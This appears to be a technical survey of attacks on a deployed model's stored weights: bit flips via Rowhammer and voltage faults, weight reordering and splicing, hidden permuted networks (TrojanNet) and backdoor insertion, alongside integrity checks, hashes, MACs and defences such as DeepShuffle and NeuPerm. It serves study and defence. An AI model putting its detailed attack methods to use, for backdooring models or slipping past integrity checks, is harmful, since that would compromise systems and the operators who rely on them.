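# Tampering with a deployed model's stored weights: reordering, altered values and integrity checks

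## How a trained model is stored and how it can be tampered with

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets these weights, and they normally do not change afterward. Whoever runs the model copies them from a file into memory, where they stay while the model answers requests. Tampering with stored weights means altering the file or the copy in memory so that the network computes something other than what its developers trained it to compute. The attacker does not need access to the training data and does not have to change the program code or the inputs.

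People can't check a model's weights by eye. A model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, and no one can tell from looking at a single weight whether it is correct.

### From a matrix to a row of bytes

Most weights are in layers that compute an output y = f(Wx + b) from a list of input numbers x. W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants (the biases), and f is a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weight in row i and column j of W sets how strongly input j affects output i.

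Memory is a sequence of bytes, so software has to store the matrix in a line and record the layout. *Crate safetensors* documents a popular file format from Hugging Face, the company that also runs a large public repository of models. The file opens with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name of each tensor (an array of numbers, such as W or b), its number format, its shape, and the byte positions where its data begin and end. The numbers follow, row after row, without gaps. In a matrix with n columns and s bytes per number, the weight in row i and column j therefore begins (i × n + j) × s bytes after the start of the matrix, counting rows and columns from zero. Only a stored number's position determines which connection it belongs to.

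*Transposing tensor files* (mmapped.blog, 2024) gives an example header that describes a matrix of 10 rows and 784 columns of 32-bit numbers. The matrix takes up the first 31,360 bytes of the data (10 × 784 × 4) and is followed by 40 bytes of biases. A matrix of this shape would suit a network that takes images of 28 by 28 pixels and scores each of the digits 0 to 9. Each digit's row takes up 3,136 bytes. If someone swapped the rows for 3 and 7, the network would probably classify most 3s as 7s and most 7s as 3s, although every number would still be in the file and the header would still be accurate.

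An attacker can do the same damage without changing any weight values. If two matrices have the same shape and format, swapping the byte positions listed for them in the header causes each to be loaded into the other's layer. A check that covers the numbers but not the header will miss the swap. Some reorderings are harmless. For example, a function-preserving permutation moves hidden neurons together with all their connections, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

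The "safe" in safetensors means that opening the file runs no hidden code, not that the weights are the right ones. Hugging Face notes that the library does not check tensor values, so even infinities can pass.

### Number formats

The effect of altering one bit depends on how the bits encode the number. *BARE-AI* (2026), a paper on hardware monitors against such attacks, covers weights stored as 32-bit floating point, two kinds of 16-bit floating point (FP16 and BF16) and 8-bit integers.

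A floating-point number has one sign bit, a group of exponent bits that set its size, and a group of fraction bits that set its finer digits. The 32-bit format splits into 1, 8 and 23 bits, FP16 into 1, 5 and 10, and BF16 into 1, 8 and 7. For ordinary values in FP16, with e for the exponent bits read as a whole number and m for the fraction bits, the value is

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

A bit flip changes one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes an FP16 weight by at most about 0.1%. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent e or subtracts 16 from it, which multiplies or divides the weight by 65,536. For example, a weight of 0.03125 becomes 2,048. Most trained weights are well below 2 in magnitude, where that bit is 0, so flipping it almost always makes the weight far larger. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025)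 flipped this bit on a commercial graphics card.

Many deployed models are quantized, meaning that their weights take up few bits, often as 8-bit integers with a shared scale factor. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, give the usual rule. The eight bits v₈ to v₁ stand for

(−128·v₈ + 64·v₇ + 32·v₆ + … + 1·v₁) × Δ,

where Δ is a step size that all weights of a layer share. With Δ = 0.01, the stored integer 5 means 0.05. Flip the lowest bit and the weight becomes 0.04; flip the highest and it becomes −1.23. That is a large change, but a bounded one, because no 8-bit weight can leave the range from −128Δ to 127Δ. Integer storage thus takes away the attacker's cheapest move, the single astronomically large weight. The step size is itself a stored number, usually a floating-point one, and a change to it rescales the whole layer.

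### The path of the weights, and who can write to them

A model's publisher can put anything into the model file. The file then passes through a repository and a download to a disk. The repository's operator, a thief with the publisher's login, or the administrator of the machine where the file ends up can replace it. An attacker at this stage has time to retrain the model and rewrite every weight, and can still produce a well-formed file.

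To run the model, software copies the weights into the main memory of the host, the computer that sends data to the accelerator. An accelerator is a chip built for neural network arithmetic, usually a graphics processor (GPU). *SparseLock* (2023), which proposes a protected accelerator, lists four potential attackers on main memory: the operating system, the hypervisor (the layer that divides one machine among several customers), a malicious application, and a person with physical access to the memory or to the bus that connects it to the processor. *Hardware Mechanisms for Memory Authentication* (Elbaz, Champagne and colleagues, 2009) treats all software attackers as a single malicious operating system that can read and write every memory location.

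*RADAR* (2021), a method for detecting altered weights while a model runs, assumes that the core of the operating system is intact, because an attacker who controlled it could break the system anyway. This is reasonable for someone who owns the machine, but less so for a customer who rents it from a company they do not trust, since that company controls the operating system. *MGX* (2020) is designed for that case and trusts only the accelerator, not the host processor or any memory outside the chip.

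The weights then go from the host to the accelerator's own memory, where they may stay for days. This memory is DRAM, a dense, cheap type of memory on separate chips beside the processor. Caches on the processor chip hold only a small part of a large model, so the processor fetches most weights from DRAM repeatedly. If a weight is altered in DRAM, the change takes effect at the next fetch and lasts until someone reloads the model, while the file on disk remains correct.

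Several customers may also share the accelerator. In *GPUHammer*, the attacker is another customer on a time-shared GPU who can run ordinary programs but has no right to touch anyone else's data. He uses Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in nearby rows. Lin and colleagues assumed in that paper that error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let memory correct or detect a small number of flips, was switched off. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption. They still caused harmful flips with ECC on, and used them to gain privileges that the attacking program should not have had. Attacker positions are therefore not fully separate, because a customer who starts with no rights over other people's memory may end up with the powers of an administrator.

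Someone who can open the case can also tamper with data on its way to the processor. Elbaz and colleagues describe an adversary who connects his own memory to the bus, and a switch that sends the processor either the genuine data or his for each request.

Papers disagree about whether an attacker can tamper with weights on the chip itself. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) treats everything on the chip as out of the attacker's reach and everything off it as exposed. *RADAR* also assumes that on-chip memory is safe. *BARE-AI* assumes the attacker can also corrupt weights in on-chip memory and caches, using methods that include voltage or clock disturbances, electromagnetic pulses and lasers. Most of these methods need equipment close to the device, so this assumption matters more for a camera on a lamp post than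 for a server in a guarded hall. Still, many memory checks keep a secret key or a reference value on the chip, and they become unreliable if an attacker can write there.

### Three kinds of tampering

Elbaz and colleagues sort attacks on memory by where the inserted data come from, and their scheme fits model files just as well.

An attacker can change the stored values by replacing them with data of their own, which Elbaz and colleagues call spoofing. Examples include flipping a single bit and substituting a file of retrained weights.

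An attacker can also take genuine data from one address and make the processor read it at another. The survey calls this splicing and describes it as a spatial permutation of memory blocks, where a block is a run of neighbouring bytes that the system handles as a unit. In the survey's example, however, the contents of address 1 also appear at address 5, and the old contents of address 5 are lost. A strict permutation, such as exchanging the rows for 3 and 7, loses and duplicates nothing. This difference matters because a check that adds up all the values will usually detect a lost block but can never detect a pure exchange.

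An attacker can replace current data with genuine data that is old or belongs to another model. In a replay, the attacker records a block that was valid at some time and later puts it back at the same address, along with any tag that proved it valid. Elbaz and colleagues note that read-only data are not sensitive to replay, because an address written only once has no older contents to restore. Weights are read-only during a single run, but operators update models and load different ones into the same memory, and each change gives an attacker an older set of genuine weights to replay. The problem is more obvious with files, because last year's release is still authentic even if it has a flaw that its publisher has since fixed, and so is a different model from the same publisher.

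### What the attacker wants

The crudest attacks aim to lower a model's accuracy overall. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few bit flips made an image classifier about as accurate as random guessing. The operator will soon notice, though perhaps not before the model has done harm.

Their own attacks are designed to be harder to notice. One makes the network misclassify a single chosen input, which the attacker does not modify; their example is an intrusion detection system that lets one particular event through. The other installs a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In both, the attacker searches for a limited number of bits to flip that will cause the wanted error on the chosen inputs and keep the answers on the rest correct. On an 8-bit image classifier, accuracy on other inputs fell by 0.09% for the single chosen error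 and by 0.05% for the backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal either attack.

These figures assume a powerful attacker who knows the architecture, all the weights and their location in memory, has some sample inputs, and can flip any bit. Anyone can get the architecture and weights of a publicly released model. A Rowhammer attacker can flip only bits in the chip's weak cells, but someone who can rewrite the file can change any bit.

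### Four kinds of tag

Most defences attach a short value to the data and check it later. Four kinds are common in the literature, and they differ mainly in who can compute them.

A checksum is a short value computed from data, without a secret or with a weak one, to reveal changes. The simplest adds up all the bytes. The sum stays the same when bytes change places, or when one byte rises by as much as another falls, so it would not detect the exchange of 3 and 7. Better checksums, such as cyclic redundancy checks, also take account of each byte's position. But they are meant to catch accidents. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes such codes in its entry *error detection code* as "designed to detect unintentional changes in the data". An attacker who can write to both the data and the checksum can compute a new checksum to match the altered data.

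A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length value computed from the entire contents of a file, including their order. According to NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, it must be infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash, or any two different inputs that produce the same hash. The second requirement prevents a dishonest publisher from preparing a harmless model for auditors and a harmful one with the same hash for everyone else. Because computing a hash requires no key, anyone who alters a file can also compute its new hash. Comparing a file's hash with a reference value therefore detects tampering only if the reference is stored where the attacker cannot change it.

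A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key, so that only a holder of the key can compute a valid tag. In a protected accelerator, the chip keeps the key, computes a MAC for each block as it writes the block to memory, and computes it again when it reads the block back. A MAC over the data alone detects changed values, but it doesn't detect a block moved together with its MAC or an old block restored with its old MAC. Elbaz and colleagues address both problems by computing the MAC over the block together with a number that differs for every address and every write. Accelerator designs often use the address and a version number that increases with each write. Anyone who can verify a tag can also forge one, because both use the same key, so a MAC can't prove to an outsider who made the tag (NIST, *message authentication code (MAC)*).

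The signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. By the definitions in NIST's *digital signature*, a valid signature gives assurance of where the data came from and that nobody has altered them since. This suits a model file, which one publisher distributes to many strangers. A valid signature does not show that the weights were good when the publisher signed them. It also does not show that the file is the latest release, because signatures on older releases remain valid.

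A tag of any kind can reveal only changes made after it is computed and before it is checked. A hash compared at download will not detect a bit that flips in GPU memory an hour later. A chip that computes MACs as the weights arrive will produce valid ones even if an attacker altered the file the week before. Checking at every read would catch the later bit flip, but this is hard to do efficiently. Elbaz and colleagues point out that with one on-chip hash for the whole of memory, the processor would have to fetch all of memory to verify any part of it. With a separate 128-bit on-chip hash for each 512-bit piece, it would need trusted storage a quarter the size of the memory it protects. Practical schemes all make compromises, which differ from one scheme to the next. We therefore need to ask of every check which of the three kinds of tampering it catches, at which stop on the path, and when.

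## When reordering weights changes the output

Swapping the rows for 3 and 7 causes errors because the software that interprets a classifier's outputs identifies each one by its position. Hidden neurons, the ones between input and output, can be reordered without changing the output if the next layer's weights are reordered to match, because only that layer uses their values. Otherwise, the output usually changes.

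### Reorderings that change nothing

Consider two consecutive layers that compute W₂ f(W₁x + b₁), where f acts on each number separately. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying a matrix by P from the left puts its rows in a new order. Then

W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) = (W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x + Pb₁).

Because f acts on each number separately, reordering before or after f gives the same result, so f(PW₁x + Pb₁) equals P f(W₁x + b₁). The transposed matrix Pᵀ then cancels P.

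A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show both outcomes. Let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), output = 3h₁ − h₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 5, so the output is 3 − 5 = −2. Swap the two neurons together with their output weights and the sum becomes −5 + 3, which is still −2. Swap the neurons alone and the weight 3 now multiplies 5 while the weight −1 multiplies 1, so the output is 14.

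The error of 16 is the difference between the two output weights (4) times the difference between the two neurons' values (also 4). For the input (2, −1), both neurons have the value 3, so the same swap has no effect. Swapping two neurons that respond alike therefore causes little error, and the error grows with the difference between their values.

The same holds in deeper networks. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for a chain of layers, in which each W_l becomes P_l W_l P_{l−1}ᵀ, so that every layer undoes the reordering of the one before it. In convolutional networks, which process images with small sliding filters, whole filters move, and the matching input channels of the next layer move with them. In a language model's attention layers, the units that can move are whole heads, which compute in parallel. *NeuPerm*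 (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) gives rules for all these cases and one exception. Many networks add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, and a reordering that crosses such a shortcut would add mismatched numbers.

The neurons in a hidden layer of 512 can be reordered in 512! ways without changing the output, a number with 1,167 digits. But a 512 × 512 matrix holds 262,144 weights, and the number of ways to arrange those has about 1.3 million digits. A shuffle that ignores the network's structure will therefore almost certainly change the output.

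### How large a disturbance a shuffle causes

Suppose the weights of a matrix W are independent, average zero and have mean square σ². If another weight w′ replaces w, the expected value of (w − w′)² is σ² + σ² = 2σ², since the cross term averages zero. If a random shuffle moves a fraction p of the N weights, the squared changes add up to about 2pNσ². The squared size of W, which is the sum of its squared weights, is about Nσ², so the expected squared change is about 2p times the squared size of W. This holds whether the weights move singly or in blocks, as long as the blocks do not resemble one another.

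Setting every weight in W to zero would give a squared change equal to W's squared size. A complete shuffle gives twice that, as much as replacing W with a new random matrix that has the same spread of values. The shuffle keeps all the same numbers, so the mean, variance and histogram stay identical, and monitoring those statistics cannot detect it. The re-permutation attack on keyed memory tags exploits a similar insensitivity to order.

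The estimate predicts that damage grows gradually as more weights are moved. If a layer's inputs had no special relation to its weights, 2p would also be the ratio of error to signal in the layer's sums, both measured as mean squares. Moving 1% of the weights would add an error of 2%, and a classifier should still classify correctly any image for which the right answer scores clearly higher than the others. At p = ½ the error would be as large as the signal.

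The estimate also doesn't distinguish function-preserving permutations from harmful ones, because both move the weights just as far. In the small example, swapping the two rows of W₁ produces a squared change of 10 against a squared size of 7, whether or not the output weights are reordered to match. The estimate ignores how training makes weights depend on one another and on the inputs the network usually receives, and that the final answer depends more on some layers than on others. It also doesn't account for an attacker who chooses the new order instead of shuffling at random.

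### Accuracy without the key

The most direct measurements come from schemes that shuffle weights to protect them. A company that sells a model to run on customers' own devices can ship it with the weights out of order and give paying customers a key that restores the order. The model's accuracy without the key shows how shuffling affects a trained network.

In *Chaotic Weights*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020) rearranged the kernels of trained image classifiers from a public collection. A kernel is the small square of weights, often 3 × 3, that connects one input channel to one output channel, so a layer's kernels form a grid. The scheme picks an S × S block of this grid, moves the kernel at each position (x, y) to (x + y, x + 2y) modulo S, and repeats this a chosen number of times. The weights inside each kernel stay together, their values don't change, and the model isn't retrained.

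The estimate can be compared with the results for one late layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The layer has 512 × 512 kernels. Accuracy is the percentage of images for which the network's top choice among 1,000 possible answers is right.

| Kernels in the shuffled square | Share of the layer (p) | Estimated disturbance (2p) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 69.76% |
| 96 × 96 | 3.5% | 0.07 | about 68.9% |
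| 256 × 256 | 25% | 0.5 | 61.49% |
| 384 × 384 | 56% | 1.1 | below 49.76% |
| 512 × 512 | 100% | 2 | 0.196% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%. Accuracy falls slowly while the estimated error is well below the signal and collapses when the whole layer is out of order, much as the estimate predicts. But the estimate does not show which layers matter most. In an earlier, smaller layer of the same network, shuffling 56% of the kernels reduced accuracy to 33.88%.

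VGG-16, an older classifier, behaved similarly. In nine of its 13 convolutional layers the scheme could shuffle all the kernels, and doing so in any one of them cut accuracy to 1% or less. In three others it could shuffle only half the kernels, because it works on a square block of kernels, and accuracy stayed higher, though below 51%. In the first layer it could shuffle only 9 of 192 kernels, and accuracy fell by 1.23 points. Damage also accumulates across layers. The accuracy of a third classifier, GoogLeNet, fell from 69.78% to 38.27% with part of one layer shuffled, to 4.76% with two layers and to 0.58% with three. Lin and colleagues usually found a damaging key within five trials, so these results do not depend on a lucky choice of order.

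An attacker who tampers with memory would move blocks sized to suit the hardware. A 512-bit block holds 16 weights of 32 bits or 64 weights of 8 bits, and its edges may not line up with those of a kernel. None of the works discussed here measures accuracy after someone reorders memory blocks of a running model. *Chaotic Weights* comes closest, with units of nine weights. Extrapolated to memory blocks, the estimate suggests that the share of weights moved matters far more than the size of the blocks. If so, exchanging two blocks in a large layer would usually go unnoticed, and scrambling most of a layer would ruin the model.

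Later locking schemes extend the idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *TransLinkGuard* (2024) reorders the rows of the matrices through which an attention layer reads its input, so the layer computes correctly only if its input arrives in the matching order. The two reorderings together form the harmless permutation, and the one applied to the input is withheld as the key. *LLA* (2025) does something similar inside the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer between the attention layers, with a key in the accelerator supplying the matching order. It selects neurons by looking for unusually large values, so that a wrong key does as much damage as possible. This fits the small example, where the error grew with the difference between the neurons' values.

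*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) shuffles all of a model's parameters in a random order seeded by a fingerprint of the device. It lists three properties a lock should have and credits shuffling with two, destruction and indistinguishability. Destruction means that the model does no better than guessing without the right fingerprint. Indistinguishability means that someone trying out fingerprints has to run each resulting model on test data to learn whether it is the right one. The paper does not credit shuffling with the third property, encryption, which makes sense because every value remains readable. Indistinguishability is a drawback for an operator, who cannot tell by inspecting the weights whether they are in the right order.

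Reordering weights is an inefficient way to break a model. *AdvParams* (2021) locks models by altering the values of as few as 23 weights, or 0.000205% of the total. Shuffling 3.5% of a single ResNet-18 layer moves more than 80,000 weights but lowers accuracy by less than one point. An attacker has little reason to shuffle weights unless a check would detect altered values, or the attacker can move data but not read or forge it, as with encrypted memory.

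### Orders chosen for a purpose

Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who reorders a network's weights before training starts (*On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*). The weights are random at that point, so a random shuffle gives training an equally good start, even though it is a huge disturbance by the 2p estimate. The attack works because the attacker puts the weights in an order that is not random.

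The attack uses two consecutive layers with ReLU. In the first weight matrix, the attacker moves the smallest weights, most of them negative, into the upper rows. Because the inputs are positive, the upper neurons mostly receive negative sums, which ReLU sets to zero. In the second matrix, the attacker places the large weights where they multiply the outputs of these zeroed neurons, and the small, mostly negative weights where they multiply the outputs of the active ones. The second layer's sums are then mostly negative, so ReLU passes on almost nothing. With an even split between small and large weights, training becomes impossible.

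A network that learns nothing would arouse suspicion, so the attacker shifts the second arrangement by a few positions, which keeps a chosen number of neurons alive. Grosse and colleagues trained 50 networks with different random starts for each setting and compared them with 50 untouched ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, untouched networks easily exceeded 98% accuracy, while the attack could hold accuracy to about 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, which shows items of clothing, accuracy fell from over 90% to slightly more than 50%. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network's accuracy fell from 65% to about 50%. The attacker had to keep very few neurons alive, since 10 were enough to learn MNIST with unchanged accuracy and 12 were enough for Fashion-MNIST.

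The weight statistics stayed the same, and the training loss curve did not look alarming. Grosse and colleagues reviewed 115 questions about failing networks on programming forums. The suggestions given for four of them might have exposed the attack, and three of those four questions were about networks that did not learn at all or whose loss diverged badly.

The networks in these experiments went through a full course of training after the attack, so their accuracy figures don't measure the effect of tampering with a deployed model. Training gave the networks a chance to recover, and many with milder reorderings did, but a deployed model would not have that chance. The finding that a deliberate order can have effects a random one can't does apply to deployed models.

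*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) describes how to hide a second working network that appears when the weights are reordered. The method, TrojanNet, first fixes a secret permutation π, then trains one set of weights w for two tasks at once. Each training step adds the network's error on a public task, with w in its normal order, to its error on a secret task, with w in the order π, and adjusts w to reduce the sum. The key is a short seed that generates π, so the people who share the secret need only a few hundred bits or a password.

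On ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, storing four tasks in one network reduced accuracy very little. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 94.45%, while one that stored four tasks, each in a different order of the same weights, reached 93.83% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the other three tasks fell by between 0.09 and 0.25 points. Without the key, the weights performed no better on the secret task than a random network.

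Guo and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any permutation of a given network solves a suspected task to a given standard. Nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-complete problems, and the paper concludes that detection is infeasible. But the proof concerns the hardest cases and does not show that a search must fail on a particular trained network. Their implementation also has a weakness, because it stores a separate set of normalization constants for each order and an inspector could count the sets. They suggest other kinds of normalization that would avoid this.

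They also report that, for many secret tasks, weights trained on the public task alone can be permuted to give a low error on the secret one. They raise this as a problem for inspectors, who would get false alarms. The finding may matter more for tampering than the hidden network does, because an attacker with full control over the order might be able to install a new function in a model trained only on its public task, without changing any values. Finding such an order takes a large computation, and installing it would mean moving a great many weights.

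El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, applied the technique to language models to control access. They released models of 180 million and 650 million parameters that behave as ordinary language models when the parameters are in their published order. A key that rearranges about 5% of the parameters unlocks further abilities. It swaps whole attention heads and whole neurons, each with its incoming and outgoing weights. Swaps within a layer would leave the model's output unchanged, so the key makes them between layers.

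The smaller model recalled all 400 invented biographies it was trained on when given the key, and none without it. With the key, the larger model beat the reference answers in over 85% of comparisons on an instruction-following test, compared with about 15% without it. El Feghali and colleagues state that the method does not work on a finished model, because permuting the positions destroys what the model has learned. They had to train both orders together from the start. The method is therefore available to a dishonest publisher, who controls the training, but not to an outsider who tampers with someone else's model.

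### Weights duplicated in transit

Faults can also put genuine weights in the wrong place as the weights travel from memory to the chip. Deep-Dup, an attack presented by Rakin and others in 2021, does this on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. Cloud companies rent out these chips, and researchers have studied designs in which several customers share one. *DeepShuffle*, by Luo, Rakin and colleagues, describes the attack and a defence against it.

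The attacker is one of the customers. He builds a circuit that suddenly draws a lot of power, which makes the supply voltage dip for everyone on the chip. If the dip comes while a package of weights is arriving from external memory, the victim's on-chip buffer keeps wrong data, such as a repeat of an earlier package. A repeat leaves some weights duplicated and others missing, so this is a form of splicing rather than a strict permutation.

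The attacker needs no knowledge of the network's architecture, weights or training data. A sensor circuit detects when weights are moving, and a search algorithm tries different moments for the faults and keeps the most damaging ones. Luo and colleagues report that faults in tens of packages out of millions were enough to make a wide range of networks fail completely. That is a far smaller share than in the *Chaotic Weights* experiments because the search selects damaging faults, while faults at random positions may cause only a trivial loss.

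The search works only because the weights arrive in the same order each time the network runs. DeepShuffle sends a layer's channels in a different order on every run, which is harmless because the accelerator can compute them independently. A voltage dip at a given moment then hits a different weight each time, so the attacker learns nothing from one run to the next. The defence needs no retraining and adds about 3% to the running time. On VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, accuracy after the attack was about 60 percentage points higher with the defence when the attacker targeted all classes, and about 93 points higher when he targeted one, although he made 2.3 times as many attempts.

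Luo and colleagues tested this on their own FPGA board with an open-source accelerator, not in a commercial cloud. DeepShuffle makes a targeted attack about as weak as a random one but does not prevent or detect the faults, so it helps only as long as random faults do little harm.

### Harmless shuffles as a defence and as a nuisance

Because weights take up so much space, attackers can hide other data in them. They can write a malicious program into the lowest bits of many weights, where it hardly affects accuracy, and have a small piece of code extract it on the victim's machine. The extraction code works only if the bits are where the attacker put them. Gilkarov and Dubin's method, NeuPerm, randomly reorders the hidden neurons along with all their connections, which scrambles the malicious program without changing the function the network computes.

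The reordering affected 76% of the parameters in the image classifier DenseNet121, 80% in ResNet-50, all of them in VGG-11 and about 60% in the language model Llama-3.2-1B. The drops in score were on the order of 0.01%. Exact arithmetic would produce no drop, but computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum. Gilkarov and Dubin report that the method also defeats MaleficNet, which hides data in weights with error correction and survives added noise and further training.

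The NeuPerm paper acknowledges that an attacker can hide the payload in the weights that NeuPerm does not move. Llama-3.2-1B has about 600 million of these. At one hidden bit per weight, a simplification used in the paper's analysis, they could hold about 75 megabytes, far more than most malicious programs need. The analysis also assumes that every hidden bit moves independently, but bits in the same row move together.

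*Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that a shuffle can be reversed if each neuron's row of weights is intact. The method compares each neuron of the shuffled network with each neuron of the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The best match gives the neuron's old position. This works because neurons that behave alike can still have quite different weights. In one pair with perfectly similar outputs, the weights had a similarity of −0.02. Even after the network was trained further, for 2% of the length of its original training, the method put every neuron of the tested layer back in its place. Sorting neurons by the size of their weights was much more fragile, because the smallest gaps between sizes were around 0.00001.

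The method requires a copy of the original network, or at least enough of each row to recognise it. A malicious program that carried this data could probably undo NeuPerm, though it would be larger and easier to spot. An operator who suspects tampering and has the original would reload it, so recovering the order is more useful to someone who wants to prove that a stranger's model is a copy of their own. Owners sometimes embed a watermark in the weights for this purpose, and the usual checks look for it at fixed positions. De Sousa Trias and colleagues point out that these checks fail after a harmless shuffle, although the watermark is still there. A file's hash also changes whether the shuffle is harmless or harmful.

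Cosine similarity doesn't detect changes in scale. If someone multiplies all of a neuron's weights by the same positive number, the neuron still matches perfectly because the direction of its weights is the same, but its output changes. A network can therefore pass the comparison with every neuron in its proper place and still produce different outputs.

Reordering neurons without changing the model's output also makes it harder to find backdoors by examining weights. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that an attacker who supplies a model can put its neurons in any order, so a detector has to give the same result for every order. TrojAI researchers tried summaries that ignore order, such as histograms of the weights. These often performed worse than the leading methods, possibly because the histograms discarded too much of the information that would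 reveal a backdoor.

A function-preserving permutation cannot remove a backdoor by itself, because the network's outputs on inputs with the trigger also stay the same. Peng and colleagues use one as a step in removing backdoors. They copy the suspect model and reorder the copy's neurons to match the original as badly as possible, which gives two models that compute the same function with very different lists of weights. They then use a small number of clean examples to train a curved path of intermediate models between the two. Models in the middle of the path still do well on clean inputs, because they are trained on clean examples, but nothing in the training preserves the backdoor, and their error on inputs with the trigger rises sharply. A second round, with the neurons aligned, restores most of the accuracy lost on clean inputs. Peng and colleagues report results comparable to the best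 existing methods on three image datasets.

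## How flipping a few bits ruins a network

In 2019, researchers reduced ResNet-18 to random guessing by flipping 13 bits. Shuffling more than 80,000 of the same network's weights, by contrast, lowered its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Flipping a bit can give a weight a value that training would never have produced, and an attacker can target weights that much of the network depends on.

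### What one flip does to a weight

In an 8-bit quantized weight, flipping one bit changes the stored integer by that bit's place value, at most 128. Flipping the top bit turns 5 into −123.

If random faults flip each bit of an 8-bit weight with a small probability p, the expected squared change in the weight is p times the sum of the squared place values, 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 16,384 = 21,845. The top bit contributes 16,384 of the 21,845, or three quarters of that expected change. In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) derive the general form of the sum, (4^B − 1)/3 for B bits, and multiply it by the sum of the squared inputs to get the error in a neuron's output.

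Floating-point weights can change far more. In the 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. In the 32-bit format, the same flip multiplies a small weight by 2¹²⁸. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625, which becomes about 5 × 10³⁷. A weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or "not a number", because the flip sets all its exponent bits to 1, a pattern the format reserves for those values.

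Flipping the sign bit of a floating-point weight turns w into −w, a change of 2|w|. The weight keeps its magnitude, so the change looks milder than an exponent flip, and a check for abnormally large values would miss it.

### Why noise averages out and one large error does not

Suppose a neuron adds up 512 products, with weights of about ±0.05 and inputs of about 1. Positive and negative products largely cancel, so the sum is typically around √512 × 0.05, or 1.1. If every weight changes by a random 1%, the errors also largely cancel, and the sum moves by only about 0.011. Similarly, pruning, which deletes a network's least important weights, does little harm because the deleted products contributed little. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of a classifier's 2.5 million parameters reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%.

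Flipping the top exponent bit of one of the 512 weights in 16-bit floating point changes it from 0.05 to about 3,277, making the sum wrong by nearly 3,000 times its usual size. The other 511 products are too small to offset the error. In an 8-bit model with a step size of 0.002, flipping the top bit changes the weight by 0.256, which shifts the sum by a little under a quarter of its usual size. The next layer then combines this neuron's inaccurate output with hundreds of accurate ones, so a random flip in an 8-bit weight seldom matters.

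A large error grows as it moves through the network. A convolutional layer applies the same kernel at every position in the image, so one altered weight corrupts a whole output channel. Every neuron that takes this channel as input multiplies the error by its own weight for the channel and adds the result to its sum. ReLU sets strongly negative sums to zero but passes strongly positive ones to the following layer at full size. By the last layer the error can outweigh everything that came from the image, and the network will then tend to give the same few answers for any image.

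Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, measured this spread as the share of a network's intermediate values that a single flip changes by more than 10%. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, a random flip in an ordinary weight typically changed 1% of the values and did not reduce accuracy. Quantized networks also keep a few numbers in a wider format, including the biases, which are often 32-bit integers. A random flip in one of these typically changed 54% of the values and lowered accuracy by 75 points. The network adds each bias to every output of its channel, so flipping one of the bias's high bits pushes the whole channel to its limit on every input.

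In the six image and audio classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues tested, the 8-bit weights made up between 90.3% and 99.8% of all parameter bits. A fault at a random position nearly always hits one of these weights. Random faults therefore make quantized models look more robust than they are against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip.

### One bit in a floating-point network

Hong and colleagues tested 19 image classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They flipped one bit at a time and measured the altered network's accuracy. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping a single one of its 32 bits could make the network lose more than 10% of its original accuracy.

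The search covered every bit of every parameter in the eight small MNIST networks. Doing the same for VGG-16 on ImageNet would have taken about 942 days, so the search was limited to the exponent bits in the CIFAR-10 networks and to the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen parameters in the ImageNet networks. The ImageNet figures may therefore miss some vulnerable parameters.

In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. In most of the networks, at least one flip destroyed over 90% of the accuracy. The damaging bit was usually the top exponent bit, and it did damage only when it went from 0 to 1. Hong and colleagues counted flip directions in five networks and found about 1.56 million damaging flips, all from 0 to 1. A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent can only shrink a weight, which does about as much harm as pruning it. The three exponent bits below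 the top one are already 1 in most weights of ordinary size, so flipping them usually shrinks the weight too.

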